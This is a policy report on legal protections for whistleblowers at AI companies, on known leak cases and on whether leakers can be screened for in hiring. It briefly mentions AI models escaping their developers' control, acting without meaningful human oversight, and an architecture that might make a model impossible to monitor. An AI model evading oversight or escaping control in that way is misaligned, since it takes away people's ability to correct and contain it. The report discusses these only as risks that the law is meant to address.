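Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

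The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

They asked the companies for four commitments. The first was to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to stop withholding vested benefits as punishment for it. The second was to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Another was to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets were protected.

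The last and most far-reaching request was that companies promise not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should try it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

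Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected at the time that this would let safety staff release confidential material on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. The signatories did not define an adequate process or explain who would decide that it had failed, so the letter does not rule this out. Blake Lemoine, for example, might well have called Google's rejection of his claim about LaMDA a failure of the process. But a company could grant the first three requests without giving anyone permission to publish confidential material.

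### Telling officials a trade secret

In 2016, Congress added an immunity to trade secret law in section 1833(b) of Title 18. Under the text in the World Intellectual Property Organization's copy of *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90*, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A separate provision covers documents filed in court under seal.

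Suppose an engineer believes that her company is hiding a security breach that the law required it to report, and her evidence includes details of a model's architecture. She can give the file to the state attorney general or to her own lawyer, and a suspicion that the company broke the law is enough. Trade-secret immunity wouldn't cover sending the same file to a newspaper. She could also lose the immunity if she sends the file to the attorney general partly to damage the company before she joins a rival, because the disclosure must be made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation.

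Section 1833(b) also covers contractors and consultants, which matters because AI companies use many outside testers. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee it never told about the immunity.

The immunity doesn't prevent her employer from dismissing her, but if she sues for retaliation, it lets her use the trade secret in the case under seal. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the file.

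Criminal prosecution is a smaller risk for a sincere whistleblower. Trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to benefit someone economically and intended or knew that the act would injure the owner. An employee who warns the public and gains nothing would be hard to convict. The company could still sue her, because a civil claim doesn't require the same proof of intent.

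### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first American statute written largely with these companies in mind. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw while making a model faster may therefore not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards.

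The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The employee doesn't have to show that any of this is illegal, so California has partly addressed the complaint in the Right to Warn letter.

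The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, however. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. Harm to children from a chatbot is serious, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk unless it threatened mass casualties or enormous losses.

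The second possible belief is that the developer has broken the same law's transparency rules. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Before 2026, an employee who saw her company skip a test it had promised to run could usually report only a broken promise. If the promise is in the published framework, she can now report a suspected violation of law, and the federal trade secret immunity may also apply.

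SB 53 lists four kinds of recipient: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to reporters or outside evaluators. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress would qualify. The tester in the earlier example, whose managers released a model that gives instructions for making a toxin, could write to the attorney general if she reasonably believed that the toxin could cause mass casualties.

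Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

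An employee who sues must first show that a protected report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Sayidali and colleagues complain that almost nobody can prove retaliation. This rule makes that easier because the employee doesn't have to show that the report was the only or main reason, though she still needs some evidence that it played a part.

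Staff outside the covered group can use an older provision, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. But section 1102.5 lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that the whistleblower chapter of SB 53 does not contain.

### The European Union

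The EU's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants who learn of a breach through their work. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. They can report inside the company or directly to the competent authority, which for the largest general-purpose models is the European Commission's AI Office.

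Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A person can go public if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success. If she meets the conditions and had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, she is not liable for revealing a trade secret.

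The directive covers breaches of EU law, including acts that technically comply with the rules but defeat their purpose. It does not cover dangers that no rule addresses. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to do this properly could be a breach.

The national laws that implement the directive mainly govern employment in the member states. An engineer in San Francisco could send evidence to the AI Office, but European law probably wouldn't protect her if OpenAI dismissed her in California.

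### Bills in Congress and other states

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, far more people than SB 53 does. It also covers more subjects. Staff could report breaches of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, and security lapses that might let outsiders, including foreign entities, steal AI technology.

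If the bill hasn't passed by early January 2027, it will lapse with the current Congress and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has had supporters in both parties, so the change doesn't necessarily hurt its chances.

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could reduce the protections that states offer. It came out of a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June 2026 and later split into several bills. The draft included whistleblower protections and would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee when Saxena (2026) wrote *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.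 Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

It's unclear whether that would include the employment provisions of SB 53. In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal law, as Lau and colleagues noted. Under that version, California could probably keep any protections stronger than the federal ones, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

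New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly concerns what companies must publish and report. For staff in New York, the state's general whistleblower law may matter more. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is legal. Public bodies include Congress and its members. In most cases they must first make a good-faith effort to notify the employer. Someone who finds a serious but not catastrophic danger could be better protected in New York than in California.

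### What company policies add

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy describes internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, bars retaliation, and recognises that staff may report possible violations of law to government agencies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

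Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the company. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, or that would stop them from revealing that they had signed such a clause.

Staff can criticise their company, but this doesn't give them permission to publish confidential material. The published policies add little to the law on who outside the company can receive information. They recognise reports to government agencies, which employers generally couldn't forbid anyway, but don't give staff a general right to take secrets to reporters or researchers. The arrangement that lets Anthropic's staff talk to a team from METR comes closest to the independent organisation that the Right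 to Warn signatories wanted, but it excludes model architectures. A company can also withdraw or rewrite its policy.

The October 2026 letter from Korbak, Balesni and Wang suggests they thought OpenAI's existing policies had not settled how staff could work with outside experts.

### The rules applied to the known cases

The table applies these laws to the cases in earlier sections, assuming that California law governed each person's employment. The analysis is based on the laws' wording and is not legal advice, and a court with more facts might decide differently. The table omits Pavel Izmailov because nobody has publicly described what he allegedly disclosed.

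| Disclosure | Main laws at the time | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemoine publishes the LaMDA transcript, June 2022 | Trade secret immunity; section 1102.5 | Not protected. The audience was the public, and a belief that a chatbot is sentient doesn't identify a breach of the law. |
| Lemoine gives a senator's office documents about alleged religious discrimination, June 2022 | The same, plus discrimination law | Possibly protected. It depends on whether the documents described unlawful discrimination, whether he gave them in confidence, and whether the office counts as a government agency. |
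| Aschenbrenner sends his security memo to OpenAI's board, 2023 | Section 1102.5 | Probably not protected, unless the memo alleged a breach of the law. It was not a leak. |
| Aschenbrenner sends a planning document to three outside researchers, 2023 | Trade secret immunity; section 1102.5 | Not protected. He wanted comments from researchers and was not reporting a violation to an official. |
| Korbak and Balesni talk to Ryan Greenblatt or METR, summer 2026 | SB 53; trade secret immunity | Probably not protected, because neither recipient is on the list in SB 53. Both men deny sharing secrets. |
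| Balesni discusses limits on hidden reasoning with a board member and an executive, summer 2026 | SB 53; section 1102.5 | Possibly protected, if he described a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. |

Wang is omitted because OpenAI's reported complaint was about her access to an executive's email, and she says she shared nothing from it. SB 53 would protect her argument for pacing AI development only if she had reported a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules. General support for a slowdown probably isn't enough.

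Whether the law protects a disclosure can depend on when it is made. In a 2023 memo, Aschenbrenner warned that foreign actors could steal OpenAI's model weights, but poor security was not obviously illegal then. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. If he sent the same memo today and had reason to think that OpenAI was breaking its framework, SB 53 might protect him, provided that his job included managing such risks. A director would probably count as a person with authority over him. The pending federal bill would protect him more clearly, since it explicitly covers security lapses and doesn't depend on his job title.

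Changing the recipient would help Korbak and Balesni more. Suppose one of them believed that Astra's design created a specific risk of the model escaping control. SB 53 would probably have protected him if he had described the design to the attorney general. He would probably have had no protection if he had told Greenblatt instead, even though Greenblatt might understand the danger much better than a state lawyer.

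Legal protection depends on what staff disclose as well as whom they tell. Balesni spoke to the right people inside OpenAI, but a proposal for an industry agreement might be too general to disclose a "specific and substantial danger". If he could show that the proposal did so, and that it contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. His use of Signal might be enough to prove this, depending on how OpenAI treated other staff who used it.

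### Should the law protect more?

One argument for wider protection is that staff can see a danger before anyone outside the company does. A regulator can't ask about a risk it hasn't heard of, and legislators often take years to make a dangerous practice illegal. Narrow laws protect staff who report a false statement on a website but not those who report a lawful decision that endangers people. California's definition of a covered employee can also exclude the person with the best evidence, because staff outside safety roles notice problems too.

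Companies can reasonably argue that wider legal protection for disclosures would make it harder to keep legitimate secrets, such as hazardous test results and unreleased designs. Once such material is public, nobody can recall it, even if the employee's fears turn out to be mistaken. Companies might also respond by letting fewer staff see sensitive findings, which would leave fewer people able to warn anyone.

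Much of this objection is about who receives the information. A confidential report to a competent authority exposes far less than an article does, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The attorney general must also strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing a report with other parts of government. Lawmakers could therefore protect every employee and cover more kinds of danger while keeping strict limits on publication. That would address most of the Right to Warn signatories' complaint without accepting their fourth request.

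The same distinction helps with hazardous detail. The tester can tell an official that the model gives workable instructions for a toxin without attaching them, and the official can request them through a secure channel. A requirement to disclose no more than necessary would handle most such cases. Trade secrets are harder to leave out, because an expert might not be able to assess a design like Astra's without knowing how it works.

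A confidential channel also depends on the people who receive the reports. An attorney general's office knows how to investigate fraud, but it may not have anyone who can judge whether a new architecture has made a model impossible to monitor. If the office does nothing with a report, an employee in California has no protected way to make the information public. In the EU, an employee in the same position is protected if she does so after waiting a few months. A similar rule in America would put more pressure on the authorities to act. But some trade secrets would become public because an office was slow or short of experts, so companies would have good reason to oppose the rule unless the authority had the staff to answer in time.

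## What moves people to disclose, and can it be foreseen in hiring?

People have disclosed AI companies' secrets out of conscience, to get comments on an idea, to help their own businesses, and by mistake. For many of the known leaks, nobody has publicly established a motive. Employers probably could not have foreseen most of them in hiring, because few people seem to take a job already planning to disclose its secrets, and a test for future leakers would wrongly flag far more people than it caught. How someone handles confidential material is better evidence, but it is misleading in several of these cases.

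### Motives in the known cases

The table sorts the cases by motive and marks whether the person stated the motive, a company alleged it or a court found it proved.

| Motive | Case | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscience | Blake Lemoine publishes his LaMDA interview | Stated by him, before his dismissal |
| Wish for feedback | Leopold Aschenbrenner sends a planning document to three outside researchers | Stated by him, after his dismissal |
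| Frustration with management | Anonymous sources at several technology companies | Described by a reporter, but not stated by any named person |
| Belief in openness | A customer's employee posts Mistral's model | Mistral alleged only that the person was "over-enthusiastic" |
| Money | An OpenAI employee bets on prediction markets | Alleged by OpenAI |
| New employer or own business | Linwei Ding copies Google's files | Proved in part, with an appeal pending |
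| New employer or own business | Xuechen Li copies xAI's files | Alleged by xAI |
| New employer or own business | A former OpenAI employee takes files back to Apple | Alleged by OpenAI; Apple denies using him to get information |
| Carelessness | Microsoft's storage link and Anthropic's two exposures | Admitted by the companies |
| Unknown | Pavel Izmailov's alleged leak, the LLaMA torrent, the recorder at OpenAI, and the press stories on Google's memo, Q*, Meta's chatbot rules and Astra | None stated or proved |

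Only Ding's motive has been tested at trial, and the theft verdict doesn't establish whom he meant to benefit. He founded his company the year after he began copying the files, so he could have started copying them for its benefit only if he was already planning the company.

Frustration is probably more common than its row suggests, since sources would rather sound worried than aggrieved. The evidence in the row on openness is also weak, because "over-enthusiastic" could describe someone who thinks all models should be public or someone who wanted to show off a good model.

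The table leaves out Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They deny disclosing any secrets, and their reasons for talking to outsiders would explain a leak only if one occurred.

People with moral objections to their company's conduct often resign instead of leaking. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left the company. Two were Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. The other six included Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He had refused to sign the exit agreement, so he could criticise the company without revealing a secret.

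### How far do spies resemble AI researchers?

The largest body of evidence on why insiders betray secrets concerns spies. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department, has collected espionage cases for about 30 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used the collection to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Coders used published sources to judge each person's strongest motive.

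Money was the only or main motive for 37% of the 67 people who began in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties, meaning that the person put another country or cause before the United States, followed at 35%. Disgruntlement was the main motive for 15%. Among those who began in the 1980s, the figure for money was 63%.

Most people in the recent group had more than one motive. Money played a part for 37 of the 67, or 55%. (Herbig's summary gives 28%, which is money's share of all the motives the coders recorded.) The desire for recognition was the main motive for only one person but played a part for 18. Most people who leak from AI companies probably have more than one motive too. A researcher who shows an unpublished idea to a respected outsider may want criticism of the idea and some credit for it.

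Herbig also warned that spies tend to view their past intentions generously after they are caught, so evidence from the time of the act is best. By that standard, Lemoine's explanation is better evidence than Aschenbrenner's, which came two months after OpenAI dismissed him.

Classic spies are a poor model for most of the people in this report. A spy hands material to a foreign government and knows that the law forbids it. Aschenbrenner says he sent his document to researchers in his own field, and that staff at his company often did the same. A researcher who puts public safety ahead of the company's interests also differs from a spy with divided loyalties, because employees don't owe a company the allegiance that a country can demand of its citizens.

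The closest match in Herbig's data is seven people whom the government prosecuted for leaks. Five gave classified information to the press or a website, one gave it to lobbyists, and one, a Navy lawyer named Matthew Diaz, sent the names of detainees at Guantanamo Bay to a legal rights organisation. Seven people are too few to give meaningful percentages, and leakers who are prosecuted aren't typical. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which identified 14 suspects and indicted none of them.

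Of the 30 people in Herbig's recent group for whom divided loyalties played any part, 13 were born in the United States. Screening by birthplace would have missed nearly half of the 30 and excluded many honest applicants. The law also restricts such screening.

### Thieves and people who make mistakes

Companies may learn more from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies insiders in business as well as government. Its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents. CERT includes an incident only if a court has convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, so of the people in the table above, only Ding would qualify. Because this rule excludes employees whom companies dismiss quietly, the collection is much more useful for studying theft than indiscretion.

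CERT's researchers found that very few people who stole intellectual property meant to sell it, according to a chapter of their book published by InformIT. Most wanted an advantage in a new job or their own business, or planned to take the material to a foreign government or organisation. The researchers had first assumed that the motive was money. The programme later modelled 48 such thefts in detail, according to the Software Engineering Institute (2011), which runs CERT.

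According to Infosecurity Magazine, a study co-written by Eric Shaw found that about 65% of intellectual property thieves had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. A quarter gave the material to a foreign company or country. Many had signed intellectual property agreements, which evidently didn't stop them.

More than half of the thieves in that study took the material within 30 days of leaving. Randall Trzeciak of CERT told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that 70% of internal data theft happens within 30 days of an employee announcing their departure. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that the risk is concentrated around departure. The Software Engineering Institute (2012) therefore proposed closer monitoring of staff who are about to leave.

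Checking only departing employees takes far less work than monitoring everyone. If a company has 5,000 staff and 10% leave each year, checking each leaver's last 30 days of work means checking about 41 people at any one time. By the study's figures, that would cover more than half of the thefts. The company also has to review what employees did before they gave notice, because they may copy files first. xAI alleges that Li did so three days before he resigned. Ding uploaded Google's files months before he left, so a 30-day check would have found only his later download to his own computer.

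Mistakes are a separate problem. *Unintentional Insider Threat* (Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, 2014) examined 35 incidents that insiders caused without meaning harm. Accidental disclosure, such as posting a file publicly or sending it to the wrong person, accounted for 49%. Another 28% involved lost or stolen devices, 17% involved outsiders who tricked staff, and 6% involved paper records. The researchers called these results preliminary because there were so few cases.

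Earlier studies found that the causes of such mistakes included time pressure, heavy workloads and confusing security tools. An employer can see few of these in an applicant. The engineer who published the source map for Claude Code might have had a perfect record until a manual step went wrong. Rejecting careless applicants would help a little, but employers can prevent more mistakes by changing how people work.

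### What an employer could see beforehand

Leaks are hard to foresee in hiring mainly because the intention to leak usually forms later. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article based largely on PERSEREC's research, states that of more than 200 convicted spies, only Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, appears to have entered government employment with malicious intentions. The others probably passed their initial checks fairly and developed money problems, grievances or new loyalties later. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began uploading files. OpenAI claims that an engineer may have joined it to steal for Apple, which would be another exception if true.

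An employer can look instead for habits of discretion, for example when interviewers ask about past projects. A candidate who explains a former employer's unpublished training method to impress the interviewer will probably be just as free with the next company's methods. One who says "I can't go into that" has shown some discretion. But the interviewer's company may want the method, which gives it a reason to overlook the warning.

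Most of the useful evidence comes after hiring, or from a previous manager who saw the person at work. Four habits are worth looking for, and the known cases provide some support for each.

Employees who ask before sharing information give the company a chance to say no. Aschenbrenner relied on his own check of the planning document, and a colleague might have caught the line that OpenAI later called confidential. But Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, and OpenAI dismissed him anyway. Permission to talk to someone may not cover every subject or app, so the company should record what it has approved.

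Lemoine published a long transcript from a document marked confidential, and he edited it for readability, not secrecy. Balesni and Aschenbrenner both say they took secrets out before sharing anything. Removing secrets shows that a person is trying to be careful, but not that he knows what is sensitive. A better test would be whether he and the security team would delete the same lines.

**Using approved channels.** Ding copied Google's files to a personal account, and xAI accuses Li of something similar. But Aschenbrenner says he used his work account for the document that got him fired. There is also no public evidence that Korbak revealed a secret on Signal.

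Reporting one's own mistakes may be the most convincing sign, because people put themselves at risk by doing it and a thief has good reason to avoid it. But if Wang's account of the executive's email is accurate, her former colleagues have learned from her dismissal to keep quiet about such errors, and OpenAI will find this sign harder to observe. Failing to report a mistake proves little, since the person may not know they made one.

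A company can misjudge even people it has known for a long time. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company had "placed enormous trust" in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, according to a note reproduced by Financial Express. If OpenAI is right about what they did, it misjudged three people it had seen at work, and if the researchers are right, it later misread innocent conduct. Either possibility is discouraging for a company that hopes to judge a stranger in an afternoon of interviews.

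Colleagues can notice more than managers do. According to the article on PERSEREC's research, in most insider incidents someone in the organisation had seen worrying behaviour but either didn't report it or reported it to people who mishandled it. A single observation can be ambiguous, though. An employee who opens files unrelated to their job may be stealing them or may just want to understand the rest of the company. At OpenAI, where code was widely readable, such browsing would have been an especially poor sign of theft.

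Deceiving the employer is probably a stronger warning sign than talking to outsiders. An employee could have an innocent reason to discuss safety with a friend at METR, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to have an intern use one's badge, as prosecutors said Ding did.

### A screening example

As an illustration, suppose a company gives all 5,000 of its staff a test meant to identify future leakers. Suppose also that 1% of them, or 50 people, would leak, and that the test catches 80% of those people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

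- It catches 40 of the 50 future leakers and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 495 of the 4,950 other employees.
- It flags 535 people in total, of whom 40 would leak, or about 7%.

More than nine in ten of the people it flags would never have leaked anything. This happens because the innocent group is 99 times larger than the guilty one, so even a small error rate produces a lot of false alarms. If p is the share of staff who would leak, s the share of them that the test catches and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person would leak is:

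(p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more leakers. If the test caught all 50 leakers, about 9% of the people it flagged would leak. If it still caught 40 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the non-leakers, 45% of the roughly 90 people it flagged would leak.

The company could also give a second test to everyone who failed the first. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 82 people would still be flagged, of whom 32 would leak. But the two tests together would miss 18 of the 50 leakers. The errors wouldn't be independent if both tests asked about similar things. An applicant who failed one personality questionnaire for being outspoken would probably fail another.

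An 80% detection rate is generous. According to the article on PERSEREC's research, nobody can build a valid predictive model for spying, because only about 200 of the more than 20 million people who have held security clearances were convicted of it. The test in the example would have flagged about two million of them to find 160 spies. Many spies presumably escaped conviction, but even if there were ten times as many, nearly everyone flagged would be innocent. Leaks from AI companies are probably more common than spying, though nobody knows by how much.

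American disability law also restricts companies' use of mental health tests, and Greitzer and colleagues warned that questionnaires on personality or tolerance for risk might count as such tests.

How the company uses the result matters as much as the test's accuracy. If it rejects everyone who fails, it turns away 495 suitable people. If it tests only candidates for the 200 posts with access to model weights, it will wrongly flag about 20 people, and it can offer them other work. About 7% of the people flagged would leak in either case, but the second policy harms far fewer suitable people.

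### Discretion and dissent

Some people are too indiscreet to be trusted with certain secrets, and it isn't unfair to keep those secrets from them. Most jobs at an AI company don't require access to model weights, for example. Indiscretion can also make a well-meant warning dangerous. If the tester in the earlier example posted the model's instructions for a toxin to prove that they worked, she would be spreading what she was worried about. Trust between companies and outside evaluators also depends on discretion, since a company whose design leaks through one careless conversation will probably tell the next evaluator less.

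Screening applicants for discretion can easily end up selecting for obedience. The people most likely to report a danger trust their own judgement, argue with managers and know experts outside the company, and a nervous security team could count each of those traits as a risk. Aschenbrenner's willingness to annoy senior people alarmed at least one colleague, but someone without that willingness might never have sent the board a memo about poor security.

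In the screening example, suppose that 100 of the 4,950 employees who would never leak would report a serious danger to the board or a regulator. A test that asks how people feel about defying a manager might flag 40 of those 100. The company would then have removed as many people willing to report a danger as future leakers, along with 455 people who were neither. It would also receive fewer complaints afterwards, and might wrongly take that as a good sign.

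Filtering can also affect those who stay. After the 2026 dismissals, Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI denies that it punished dissent, but if staff can't tell whether colleagues were fired for indiscretion or dissent, the cautious ones will probably avoid both.

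A company can test for the two things separately. It could give a candidate an invented file in which a model has produced workable instructions for a toxin, and tell her that her manager intends to release the model anyway. A good answer would be to report the problem to someone above the manager, or to the authorities, and to leave the instructions out of the first message. Sending the whole file to a friend at a university would be a bad answer, and so would doing nothing. Candidates can rehearse the right answer, so the exercise won't catch a determined liar, but it would at least show whether the company's interviewers prefer the candidate who does nothing.

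Employers also influence whether their staff want to leak. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) calls the goodwill of insiders essential to keeping intentional risk low, and Gardner and colleagues report that insiders misbehave less where staff feel the organisation supports them. This is a correlation, and badly run companies may have both unhappy staff and weak security. But it fits the cases in which people first warned their managers and came away thinking nobody had listened.

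The hardest candidate to judge is one who would keep secrets, use every internal channel and write to the attorney general, but would publish if all of that failed and she believed lives were at stake. No test can rule her out as a future leaker, because she might become one. A company has an understandable reason not to hire her for a job with access to weights or unreleased designs, but the public has a better reason to want her among the staff who see safety tests, because secrets there are less likely to help a rival and more likely to matter to everyone else.
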